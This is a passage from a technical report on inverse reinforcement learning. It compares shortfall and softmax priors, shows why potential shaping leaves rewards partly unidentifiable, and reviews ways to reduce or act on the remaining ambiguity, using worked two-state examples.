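This difference reflects the samplers more than the priors. The shortfall method drew policies that already fitted the record, whereas the softmax method drew reward functions from its prior and gave most of them almost no weight. A better sampler for the softmax model might have removed the difference. The random environments tested only the softmax version of the hierarchical model, so the evidence for the shortfall prior comes only from the chain.

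### Is it a more natural assumption?

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call the shortfall prior "more natural" than a parametric form such as softmax. One reason to agree is that an expert on driving or medicine may have a good idea of how much value a practitioner typically loses, but probably not of the practitioner's inverse temperature. The shortfall prior also allows policies that softmax excludes, such as being careful in B and careless in A.

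This approach is less natural in other respects. The observer can never learn how competent the demonstrator is, because the record changes its beliefs about the policy but not about ε. In the softmax model, by contrast, a long run of good choices raises the estimate of η. The size of a shortfall also depends on the units of reward, so a rate of 3 has no definite meaning without a fixed reward scale.

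States that the demonstrator never visits cause a further problem. Suppose the observer has watched the demonstrator stay in B a thousand times but has never seen it in A. If the observer assumes that the demonstrator would choose at random in A, the resulting policy has a shortfall of 1/3 under "likes B". This counts against "likes B" even though all the observed behaviour is consistent with it.

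One can drop softmax without favouring indifference. Laidlaw and Dragan's model still assigns each whole policy a probability given the reward, and this probability grows exponentially with the policy's expected reward. An indifferent agent is equally likely to follow any policy, so it is less likely than an agent that likes B to follow the best policy for B. If we allow only the four policies that never randomise, start the agent in A and set the exponent's coefficient to 3, observing "switch in A, stay in B" gives a probability of 0.71 to "likes B", 0.26 to "indifferent" and 0.02 to "likes A".

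Later work on the shortfall idea has tended to return to softmax. Tossou and Dimitrakakis found that inference is hard when the set of reward functions is infinite, and their simplified version uses a softmax policy. Of the models from 2011 that they tested on blackjack, a grid world and tic-tac-toe, the original softmax sampler did best. The demonstrators were optimal, which should also have suited the shortfall prior.

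Villin and Dimitrakakis also infer the policy first, but then weight each reward function by exp(−c × gap), where the gap measures how far the policy is from optimal. With c = 3 and the shortfall as the gap, this gives the same 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 in the two-state example. In their three-player games, using a gap based on lost value, with a bonus for randomness, led to an error of 0.39 in estimating how much agents cared about each other, about ten times the softmax model's error.

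The policy-first method beat softmax only when the gap measured the distance from a softmax response. With that gap, η = 2 and c = 3, the method would assign a probability of 0.91 to "likes B" and 0.09 to "indifferent" in the two-state example. It breaks the tie because it assumes, as softmax does, that an indifferent agent chooses at random. The simulated agents also chose by a form of softmax. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether such gaps capture human irrationality.

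The best evidence from people comes from econometrics. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, weight each candidate value by exp(−λ × regret), where regret is what the player lost per round compared with the best fixed action in hindsight. In one game, the observer knew all the row player's payoffs except x, the payoff when both players chose their first option. Assuming equilibrium play gives an estimate of 13.7 for x, and minimising regret over whole numbers gives 13. But regret rises slowly as x falls below 13 (0.33 at x = 10) and steeply as x rises above it (1.47 at x = 16), so the weighted average is 10.2, close to the true value of 10.

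Over 108 sessions of such games, the typical error was 2.29 for the weighted average, 3.25 for minimum regret and 3.41 for equilibrium. The weighted average also did best in experimental advertising auctions. These results show that allowing for imperfect choice improves estimates of human values, but Nisan and Noti did not compare the weighted average with softmax. The known payoffs fixed the units and ruled out a player who was indifferent to everything, so the weighted average avoided the two main weaknesses of the shortfall prior.

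A limit on the shortfall reveals more when the observer knows it and can compare several demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies an observer who sees an optimal expert and weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some amateurs. It proves that the weaker experts can greatly shrink the set of compatible reward functions.

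In the two-state world, if an optimal expert switches in A and stays in B, the reward in B must be at least as high as in A. Suppose an amateur with the same values always stays where it is, and the observer knows that it loses at most 0.2 by doing so. Staying in A loses exactly the difference between the two rewards, so the reward in B is at most 0.2 higher than in A. The two rewards could still be equal.

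## Which reward functions can no amount of behaviour tell apart?

A longer record lets the observer estimate the demonstrator's policy more precisely. But even if the observer knows the policy exactly and assumes the correct choice model, several reward functions may still produce that policy, in which case no further behaviour in the same environment can separate them. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it to a set. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) derives these sets for several kinds of data, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends that analysis.

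### Rewards that make every policy optimal

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero. An observer who assumes only that the demonstrator acts optimally can therefore explain any behaviour with this reward function.

Skalse and Abate call a reward function trivial if all policies earn the same under it. Some trivial reward functions are not zero everywhere, and can even look like strong preferences. In the two-state world with γ = 0.5, suppose an agent receives 2 for switching from A to B, loses 2 for each step it stays in B, loses 4 for leaving B, and gets nothing for staying in A. If it starts in A, moves to B and stays there, it collects 2 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 0, the same as if it had never moved. If it starts in B, it loses 4 in total whatever it does.

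If a demonstrator follows softmax choice and takes one action 73 percent of the time, it is not indifferent, because an indifferent agent would take every action equally often. But the transformation that disguised the zero reward also works on every other reward function, and it leaves the softmax choice probabilities unchanged.

### Potential shaping

The trick is to attach a number to each state, here 0 to A and 4 to B. We then change the reward for every step by adding γ times the number of the state where the step ends and subtracting the number of the state where it begins:

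R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The function Φ that gives the numbers is called a potential, and changing the reward in this way is called potential shaping. The new reward can depend on the next state s′ as well as on the state and action, and this dependence will matter when the environment changes.

Shaping has no effect on choices because the added terms cancel along any path. The potential added on arriving in a state disappears again one step later:

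r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ × (r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = r₀ + γr₁ + … − Φ(s₀)

Whatever the agent does, its total reward changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where it starts. All the Q-values in a state therefore change by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between Q-values.

The table shows "likes B" and two reward functions we get by shaping it. The last two columns give the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward of an agent that starts there and acts optimally.

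| Potentials of A and B | Stay in A | Switch in A | Stay in B | Switch in B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 ("likes B") | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 4 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In all three rows, switching is better than staying by 0.5 in A, and staying is better than switching by 0.5 in B. With η = 2, all three agents take the better action with probability 0.731, so an observer could watch them forever without finding any difference.

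The three agents have different likes and dislikes, though. The first enjoys being in B. The second dislikes being in B, but it is rewarded for going there and heavily penalised for leaving. The third doesn't care where it is and only dislikes staying in A or leaving B, as if it had a habit of leaving A and staying in B.

### Next-state redistribution

The second kind of change, next-state redistribution, alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose the switch in A works nine times out of ten, and switching brings 0 whether it works or not. We could instead give the agent a reward of 1 when the switch works and −9 when it fails. The expected reward is still 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so an agent that maximises expected reward makes the same choices. Redistribution can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens.

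Skalse and Abate prove that, given the transition function, the discount factor and η, two reward functions produce the same softmax policy if and only if potential shaping and next-state redistribution can turn one into the other. The same holds for the maximum causal entropy policies of Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey. If η is unknown, the policy doesn't determine the scale of the rewards either.

Economists had reached much the same result earlier. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that two reward functions over states and actions differ only by a potential if they lead to the same choice probabilities in a dynamic discrete choice model.

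*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains the size of the gap by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward function over states and actions consists of n × k numbers. A policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. In the two-state world, the observer needs four numbers and gets two. One of the missing numbers doesn't matter, because giving both states the same potential only adds a constant to every reward. The other is the difference between the potentials of A and B.

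Cao and colleagues also prove that for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and any choice of state values, exactly one reward function over states and actions yields both. They work with the maximum causal entropy model, but the state values can be chosen just as freely under the softmax model of 2011. Behaviour shows how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good it is to be in that state.

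This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to help the agent. By the values in the table, if we could move an agent from A to B ourselves, this would raise the first agent's total from 1 to 2, lower the second's from 1 to −2, and leave the third's unchanged. All three behave the same way, so we cannot tell from their behaviour whether to move a given agent.

### What optimal behaviour leaves open

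An optimal demonstrator reveals even less than a softmax one. A softmax demonstrator's action probabilities reveal the size of the difference between two Q-values, whereas an optimal demonstrator always takes the better action, however small the difference.

Skalse and Abate describe the resulting set as all the reward functions that can be built by giving each state any value, then choosing rewards so that every optimal action achieves exactly its state's value and every other action falls short by any amount. If the demonstrator always switches in A and stays in B, the observer can vary the values of both states, as with softmax, and also the amounts by which staying in A and switching in B fall short.

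Suppose we start from "likes B" and add a penalty of 100 for leaving B. The best policy is still to switch in A and stay in B, and it would be the same if the penalty were instead for staying in A. But the two reward functions rank worse policies differently. An agent that never moves does far better than one that switches at every step under the first penalty, but far worse under the second if it starts in A. An observer needs to know which reward function is right if they can't carry out the best policy, but not otherwise.

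Whether behaviour can rule out the zero reward depends on how the agent breaks ties. In their main result for optimal behaviour, Skalse and Abate assume that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time. An agent that never stays in A must then prefer to leave, which rules out the zero reward. But if an indifferent agent might take the same action every time, the zero reward fits again, and an observer who settled on it could do anything. Skalse and Abate show that with such a tie-breaking rule, even unlimited data no longer guarantee that the inferred reward leads to the right optimal policies.

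### Why the same environment is safe

For a softmax demonstrator, this ambiguity doesn't matter if the agent or its helper will act in the environment where the observer collected the data. For a given starting state, shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's total reward, and redistribution leaves expected totals unchanged. All the reward functions in the set therefore rank policies in the same order. The observer can pick any of them, and the policy that is optimal for it will also be optimal for the demonstrator's real reward function.

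Averaging these reward functions also preserves the ranking of policies. The mean of several shaped versions of a reward function is another shaped version of it, whose potential is the average of theirs. If the versions also differ in scale, the mean is a rescaled version, which has the same ranking. This kind of ambiguity therefore doesn't worsen the policy chosen by acting on the posterior mean, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did.

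The guarantee holds only if the choice model is correct and the transitions and discount factor stay the same. It therefore doesn't cover forecasts of behaviour in changed surroundings, which are the main reason to infer rewards. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy does.

### A new discount factor

Shaping cancels only if the potential the agent gains on reaching a state equals, after discounting, the potential it loses one step later. The old discount factor is built into the reward function, so using that function with a new discount factor leaves a remainder.

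With potentials of 0 and 4, the rewards are 0 for staying in A, 2 for switching to B, −1 for staying in B and −3 for leaving it. At γ = 0.9, an agent that moves from A to B and stays there gets 2 now and −1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 2 − 9 = −7. An agent that stays in A gets 0. An agent that starts in B would lose 10 by staying and 3 by leaving at once, so the optimal agent goes to A and stays there. Under "likes B", the optimal agent still goes to B, where it collects a discounted total of 10. If an observer inferred the second reward function from an impatient demonstrator that likes B, and used it to plan for a patient one, the plan would choose A when the agent should be in B.

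A much smaller change in γ can have the same effect if B's potential is large enough. If the potential of B is c and that of A is 0, the remainder is a penalty of c × (γ − 0.5) for each step that ends in B. Ending a step in B also brings a reward of 1 on the next step, which is worth γ after discounting, so the agent heads for A once the penalty exceeds γ. This happens when γ rises above 2/3 if c = 4, but γ = 0.51 is already enough if c = 60.

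Skalse and Abate prove that the example generalises. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the discount factor changes at all, every set of indistinguishable reward functions contains pairs whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. This holds for any choice model that shaping does not affect and any environment where the agent's actions influence what happens next.

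### A new transition function

Potential shaping still has no effect on behaviour when the transitions change, as long as the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The shaping terms cancel along every path, whatever the transition probabilities. Redistributing reward among an action's outcomes can affect behaviour after such a change, because the action's expected reward depends on how likely those outcomes are.

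Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When the agent tries to go right, it moves directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. Trying to go right gives an average reward of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second, the same as under the first, and trying to go up or down averages 0 under both. The agent therefore behaves identically under either reward function. If the grid stops being slippery and every move goes where the agent intends, the agent goes right under the first and left under the second.

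The theorem for transition functions is as strong as the one for discount factors. It applies even if the two transition functions differ only slightly and in a single state.

The problem can remain even when rewards depend only on the state and action, as they mostly have in this report's examples. Such rewards leave nothing to redistribute between outcomes, but Skalse and Abate note that shaping and redistribution can still work in combination. The shaped reward for an action then includes the expected potential of the next state, computed with the old transitions. When the transitions change, that part of the reward is out of date.

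We can see this by swapping the effects of "stay" and "switch" again. The table shows where an optimal agent ends up under each of the three reward functions.

| Potentials of A and B | Original world | γ = 0.9 | Actions swapped, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 ("likes B") | B | B | B |
| 0 and 4 | B | A | A |
| 1 and 2 | B | B | A |

The third reward function rewards switching in A and staying in B for their own sake, so the agent gets stuck in A, just as an observer who copies the old policy does. One of the reward functions that fit the data therefore only reproduces the old policy, and an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that happens to choose it does no better than copying.

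These theorems rule out a guarantee that transfer will succeed, but they don't show that it will usually fail, since that depends on which member of the set the observer picks. An observer could also restrict the candidates in advance. For example, if a reward function can be nonzero for only a single transition, no two candidates differ by shaping. Skalse and Abate point out that such restrictions help only if the real reward function satisfies them too.

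### What a posterior does with a tie

A Bayesian observer doesn't have to pick one reward function, but must still divide belief among those that fit equally well. If R and R′ produce the same policy, then P(D | R) = P(D | R′) for every possible record D. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R | D) / P(R′ | D) = P(R) / P(R′)

The ratio of the posteriors is the ratio of the priors, after one observation or after a billion.

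In the tests of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, the reward prior was flat between 0 and 1, and the prior density of η was exp(−η). "Likes B" already fits within that range. The version with potentials of 0 and 4 runs from −3 to 2, so we add 3 to each reward and divide by 5. This gives 0.6 for staying in A, 1 for switching to B, 0.4 for staying in B and 0 for leaving it. The differences between Q-values are also divided by 5, so the agent needs η = 10 to behave as it did with η = 2.

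The flat prior gives the two reward functions equal density, but the prior on η makes the density of the first combination exp(−2)/exp(−10) = e⁸, or nearly 3,000, times that of the second. Here the prior happens to favour the simpler explanation. But Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis chose it to express a view about how reliably agents choose, not about whether they like being in B. An exponential prior with a mean of 10 instead of 1 would have given a ratio of only e^0.8, or about 2.2.

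So far we have compared only two points in the set, but we can also calculate how much of the whole posterior falls on reward functions that would send an agent to A at γ = 0.9. Suppose the observer has seen unlimited behaviour from the demonstrator that likes B and has η = 2, and gives each of the four rewards a flat prior between 0 and 1. With the 2011 prior on η, the posterior probability of these reward functions is about 1 in 8,000. It is 14 percent for an observer who was certain from the start that η = 10, and zero for one who was certain that η = 2. All three observers predict the demonstrator's choices in the original world perfectly.

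The difference arises because rewards must lie between 0 and 1. A less reliable agent needs larger differences in reward to produce the same choices. These take up more of the range, leaving hardly any room for potentials at η = 2 but plenty at η = 10.

The data show that the agent heads for B when γ = 0.5, but only the prior determines the relative weights of the reward functions that explain this behaviour. If an observer reports a probability of 0.9999 that a patient version of this agent would head for B, a reader who sees only the posterior can't tell that it depends on the prior in this way, and may think the observer learned it from the data. It would help to report how much the probability of each such prediction changes under other reasonable priors.

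### How economists break the tie

Economists face the same ambiguity when they forecast the effects of new policies. Some describe the whole set of answers that the data allow instead of adding assumptions until only one remains, an approach that Skalse and colleagues adopt from econometricians such as Charles Manski. In dynamic discrete choice, analysts more commonly fix the potential by a normalisation. They choose one action in each state, the anchor, and treat its reward as known, usually zero. This is just enough to fix the potential, which has one free number per state.

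Kang sets out how the rest of the reward function follows, in the version of the model with soft Q-values and η = 1. The logarithm of an action's probability equals its Q-value minus the value of the state, V(s). The anchor's reward is zero, so its Q-value is γ times the expected value of the next state. Putting these together gives an equation that contains only V and things the analyst already knows:

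V(s) = γ × Σ T(s′ | s, anchor) × V(s′) − ln π(anchor | s)

It has exactly one solution. Given V, the probabilities determine all the Q-values, and each reward is the corresponding Q-value minus γ times the expected value of the next state.

Suppose the analyst takes staying as the anchor in both states of the two-state world. The demonstrator stays in A with probability 0.269, so V(A) = 0.5 × V(A) + 1.31, which gives V(A) = 2.63. It stays in B with probability 0.731, so V(B) = 0.5 × V(B) + 0.31, which gives V(B) = 0.63. The reward for switching in A is then 2.63 − 0.31 − 0.5 × 0.63 = 2, and the same calculation gives −2 for switching in B. Dividing by η = 2 converts these to 1 and −1 in the units of our example.

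The analyst would conclude that the agent gains 1 by moving to B, loses 1 by moving back and gets nothing from being in either place. If the agent really likes B, this is wrong, because staying there brings 1. At γ = 0.9, the analyst would still correctly predict that the agent goes to B, but would wrongly predict that it goes to A in the world with swapped actions.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, since it doesn't limit which choice probabilities the model can fit. That is true for the observed environment, but in forecasts about a different one, the anchor is a factual claim that can be false. In some applications, the analyst has independent evidence for it. In Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, for example, the anchor was replacement, whose cost is part of the model's specification and doesn't have to be inferred from the choices. It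 is harder to think of an action whose value to a person we know in advance in every situation, on the same scale as everything else the person cares about.

Researchers in machine learning have more often restricted the form of the reward function. If the reward depends only on the state, the two shaped versions in the example are ruled out, since both give different rewards for staying and switching in the same state. Any shaping adds γΦ(A) to the reward for one action and γΦ(B) to the reward for the other. These are equal only if A and B have the same potential, so the observer can determine the reward function up to a constant. Kang states the general condition, which is that only a constant potential keeps the reward independent of the action. Whether this holds depends on the transitions.

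Justin Fu and colleagues relied on this idea in 2017 for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's while trying to separate the reward from the potential. According to Kang, the separation works only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. The first condition is also a strong assumption about the agent, because it rules out anyone who minds the effort of switching, or who would be content in either place but hates to leave.

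## What further observations reduce the ambiguity, and how should one act on what is left?

Changing the environment can distinguish reward functions that behaviour in the original environment could not. In the two-state world at γ = 0.9 and η = 2, an agent that likes B stays there with probability 0.86, whereas an agent with the shaped reward function (potentials of 0 for A and 4 for B) stays with probability 0.20. The odds in favour of "likes B" rise by a factor of about 4.3 each time a patient demonstrator stays in B and fall by a factor of about 5.7 each time it leaves. If the demonstrator does like B, an observer who initially considered the shaped reward a thousand times as probable would typically reach even odds after about seven choices.

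### Two environments with one reward

We can extend this to every shaped version of "likes B". Let A have a potential of 0 and B a potential of c. At γ = 0.5 all these reward functions produce the same choices, whatever c is. At any other discount factor, the action that leads to B beats the alternative by

γ − c × (γ − 0.5)

At γ = 0.9 this is 0.9 − 0.4c, so the observer can work out c from the choice probabilities. If the patient demonstrator heads for B 86 percent of the time, the difference between the Q-values is 0.9 and c must be 0.

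Cao and colleagues prove a general version for agents that follow the maximum causal entropy model, which makes the same predictions as softmax choice in this example. Suppose the observer knows the policies of two agents that share a reward function but have different discount factors or transition functions. If the two environments differ suitably, at most one reward function, up to an added constant, fits both policies.

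A change to the reward can't be detected in an environment if it is a potential shaping there. It can't be detected in either of two environments if it is a shaping in each, possibly with different potentials. "Suitably" refers to Cao and colleagues' requirement that only a constant change is undetectable in both. The shaped reward above differs from "likes B" by 0 for staying in A, 2 for leaving it, −2 for staying in B and −4 for leaving it. At γ = 0.9, a shaping that takes 2 from staying in B needs a potential of 20 there. It would then add 18 to the reward for leaving A, not 2, so the change is detectable.

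Visible differences in behaviour can still be small. With potentials of 1 and 2 and γ = 0.9, the agent that dislikes staying in A or leaving B heads for B 73 percent of the time, while an agent that likes B does so 86 percent of the time. Overcoming thousand-to-one odds would now take about 150 choices instead of seven. Cao and colleagues note that when the two environments are nearly alike in their effects, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

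### A test for the environments

The condition is hard to check as Cao and colleagues state it, but Rolland and colleagues turn it into a calculation in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Rolland and colleagues place I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side for each action, then stack the results into one matrix. With n states, the observer can identify the reward function up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows.

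In the two-state world the rank has to be 3. Either raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 or keeping γ at 0.5 and swapping the effects of the two actions achieves this. On a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant from two experts who differed only in their discount factor, or only in how often their moves went astray. The test needs accurate transition probabilities, because a tiny error can change the rank.

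Some rewards remain hidden however many experts we observe. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes regardless of what the agent does. An agent that enjoys sunshine gets the same extra reward under every policy, so its choices never reveal this preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function is never identifiable when the state contains a variable of this kind. Many economic models include one, since a single investor or firm usually can't influence market conditions.

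This matters less if we only want to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues also give a rank condition for when every reward function that fits the observed experts leads to an optimal policy in a given new environment. They tested it on a grid where wind pushed the agent. After four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, adding more experts gave no further information about the reward. The inferred reward was still wrong, but it produced the right policy under winds that none of the experts had faced. However, if we could change the wind, we could not use the inferred reward to decide whether to do so on the agent's behalf.

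Restricting the form of the reward also helps. In a model of a firm with random productivity, the matrix had rank 552, but identifying the reward required rank 799. Rolland and colleagues could recover the reward exactly when they assumed it was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, though this assumption excludes any other motive the firm's managers may have.

### Unknown discount factors

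These results assume that the observer knows how patient each expert is. Suppose the observer of the two-state world wrongly believes that the patient demonstrator has γ = 0.6 instead of 0.9. Solving 0.6 − 0.1c = 0.9 gives c = −3. The resulting reward function assigns 2.5 to staying in B and 4 to leaving it, and reproduces both policies exactly.

Yao and colleagues found the same problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. In a small test environment with two experts, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, reproduced both policies for each pair of discount factors they tried. About 40 percent of these reward functions transferred badly to new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted the experts' policies, both in this environment and in two others.

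A third expert adds one unknown, their discount factor, so observing them helps if their policy provides more than one independent number. In the two-state world it provides only one, because every agent with one of these reward functions is as likely to switch in A as to stay in B. Some discount factor will fit that number for almost any c, so the third expert doesn't help there.

### Do two people share a reward?

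The theorems also assume that both policies come from the same reward function. Suppose the patient demonstrator is a different person, who likes B only 5/9 as much as the impatient one and so heads for B 73 percent of the time. An observer who assumes a shared reward will solve 0.9 − 0.4c = 0.5, get c = 1, and conclude that neither person cares about being in B and that both dislike staying in A or leaving B. In the world with swapped actions, the observer would then predict that both people end up in A, when both would go to B.

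The data can sometimes provide evidence against the assumption that demonstrators share a reward function. In the two-state world, a reward function has three unknowns once we ignore the constant, and two policies supply four numbers. If the patient demonstrator switched in A 86 percent of the time but stayed in B only 73 percent of the time, no shared reward function could explain both policies. But the weaker liking for B passes this test, so a good fit doesn't prove that the reward is shared. A failed test doesn't prove that the rewards differ either, because the choice model may be wrong.

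A shared reward is most plausible where people have a common purpose, as clinicians treating the same patient do, and is a poor default for personal tastes. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert whose environment changes, which avoids comparing people but requires the expert's values to stay the same. A new tax probably won't change how much a driver values comfort, but moving to another country or having a child may change what a person wants as well as what they can do.

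If we are unsure, we can use a hierarchical prior like the one Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed, which lets each person's reward differ.

### Asking questions

An observer can also seek out informative observations. Chajewska et al. (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, choose the question with the highest value of information, the expected improvement in the decision from learning the answer. They stop asking when the expected loss from acting on what they know falls below a threshold.

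*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats preference elicitation as a sequential decision problem. A program must make one decision for a user whose utility function it doesn't know. It starts with a probability distribution over utility functions. At each step it either makes the decision or asks a question. A typical question asks the user to compare an outcome with a gamble. Each question carries a penalty, and the answer may be wrong. The program updates the distribution by Bayes' rule after each answer, and evaluates each question by its effect on later questions and the final decision.

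Looking only one question ahead can be a serious mistake. In Boutilier's example, six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, with utilities around 0.95, and dislikes the other four, with utilities around 0.05, but the program lacks information about which two the user likes. For each neighbouring pair, one decision yields either outcome with equal probability. There is also a safe decision worth about 0.75.

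Suppose the program asks about one outcome and learns that the user likes it. Two pairs are still possible, and the best gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.725. This is below 0.75, so the program would still choose the safe decision. No single answer can change that choice, so a program that looks one step ahead asks nothing. But if the answers are reliable, three questions are always enough to find the pair, which raises the expected utility to 0.95. Boutilier deducts 0.02 for each question, so the total deduction is at most 0.06.

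Planning the whole conversation takes a lot of computation, however. With only four outcomes, it took over three hours on a computer of the time, and the approximations sometimes led the program to repeat itself or ask nonsensical questions.

### Choosing the task

Amin and colleagues choose tasks instead of questions. A person has an unknown intrinsic reward for each state that stays the same across tasks, and each task adds a known reward. In their self-driving car example, the task reward is for parking successfully, and the intrinsic reward covers things like not boxing in the neighbours.

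A learner that may design the tasks can find the intrinsic rewards by binary search. It builds an environment where, in each state, the person can either remain forever or move to a reference state whose total reward is zero. The person remains if the state's intrinsic and task rewards add up to more than zero. The learner adjusts the task rewards from one task to the next so that each task halves the range of possible intrinsic rewards for every state. If the intrinsic rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

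The method resembles the way an analyst varies the odds of a gamble to find the utility of carrying an umbrella. An optimal demonstrator ordinarily shows only which action is better, but adding a known reward to the other action and varying it until the choice switches shows by how much. This works only if the person adds the designer's rewards to their own values on the same scale. The person must also never make mistakes, because one wrong choice permanently confines the binary search to the wrong half of the range.

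Usually the learner can't choose its tasks. In a second version of the problem, the tasks arrive in any order, and the learner proposes a policy for each. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person demonstrates what to do. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the reward functions still possible and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner encloses the remainder in a smaller one. With d unknown rewards, the number of mistakes is at most

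2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

For ε = 0.01, this allows 23 mistakes with one unknown reward and 1,571 with ten. Amin and colleagues also prove that, for any method, the worst-case number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × ln(1/ε).

The bound holds even if the learner never identifies the reward function. If the same task recurs, one demonstration shows the learner how to do it, and the remaining ambiguity does no harm. The learner may make a mistake on an unfamiliar task, but that mistake provides information about the reward function.

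### Choosing where to watch

Recent Bayesian methods allow for demonstrators who make mistakes. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced the rule of starting each demonstration where the observer expects to learn most about the reward. In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues added a rule for observers who mainly want to act well. Under this rule, the observer seeks information about whether its current policy makes errors that lose a lot of reward. Once it knows that one action is better than another, it has no reason to find out how much better, whereas an observer trying to learn the reward may keep asking for demonstrations.

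Simpler rules can fail completely. One earlier method starts demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a "jail" that the agent can't leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert chooses at random there. The method started every demonstration in the jail and learned nothing useful. Both information-based rules led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

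Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations their rule needs to find a policy that probably loses little. For the two-state world with η = 2, the limit is about 155,000 if the policy must lose less than 0.1 with a probability of at least 0.9. The number needed in practice is much smaller. On a grid of 100 squares with two possible starting points, a version of the rule that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the same standard within 50 queries, each about a single action. On a smaller grid where the agent could start anywhere, the new rules did about as well as the 2018 rule that looks for the largest possible loss.

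All these rules choose a starting state within one environment, so removing the ambiguity from potential shaping requires changing the environment. If "likes B" and its shaped version are equally probable, one choice after such a change, at γ = 0.9, gives the observer about a third of the one bit of information needed to tell which is right. Bajgar and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Thomas Kleine Buening, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis that can address this problem by selecting the transition function for each demonstration.

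### Acting on the remaining rewards

When the observer has to act, several reward functions usually remain possible. Take the earlier case, where we move an agent from A to B ourselves at γ = 0.5. This raises its total reward by 1 if it likes B, and lowers it by 3 if it has the shaped reward with potentials of 0 and 4. Suppose our posterior assigns probability 0.9 to the first possibility and 0.1 to the second.

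Acting on the posterior mean maximises the expected return. Here it means moving the agent, for an average gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

A risk-averse observer gives more weight to bad outcomes. One common criterion is conditional value at risk, the average result over the worst part of the distribution. Bajgar and colleagues mention it as an alternative objective for policies based on their 2026 posterior. The agent has the shaped reward in half of the worst 20 percent of cases. Moving the agent therefore gives an average result of (−3 + 1)/2 = −1 over those cases, so we should leave it where it is.

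Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, pick the choice whose largest possible loss is smallest, considering every reward function that fits the data without assigning probabilities to them. For planning, the loss is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Moving the agent loses 3 if it doesn't like B, and leaving it loses 1 if it does. A random choice can have a smaller worst-case expected loss than either. If we move the agent with probability ¼, the expected loss is ¾ × 1 = 0.75 if it likes B and ¼ × 3 = 0.75 if it doesn't.

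| Choice | Gain if it likes B | Gain if it has the shaped reward | Average gain | Average of the worst 20% | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1 | −3 | **0.60** | −1.00 | 3.00 |
| Move with probability ¼ | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.15 | −0.25 | **0.75** |
| Never move | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1.00 |

The three criteria lead to three different choices (in bold) from the same evidence. The posterior mean is the natural criterion if we trust the probabilities, but here they may come almost entirely from the prior. The risk-averse criterion uses the same probabilities, so it also depends on the prior.

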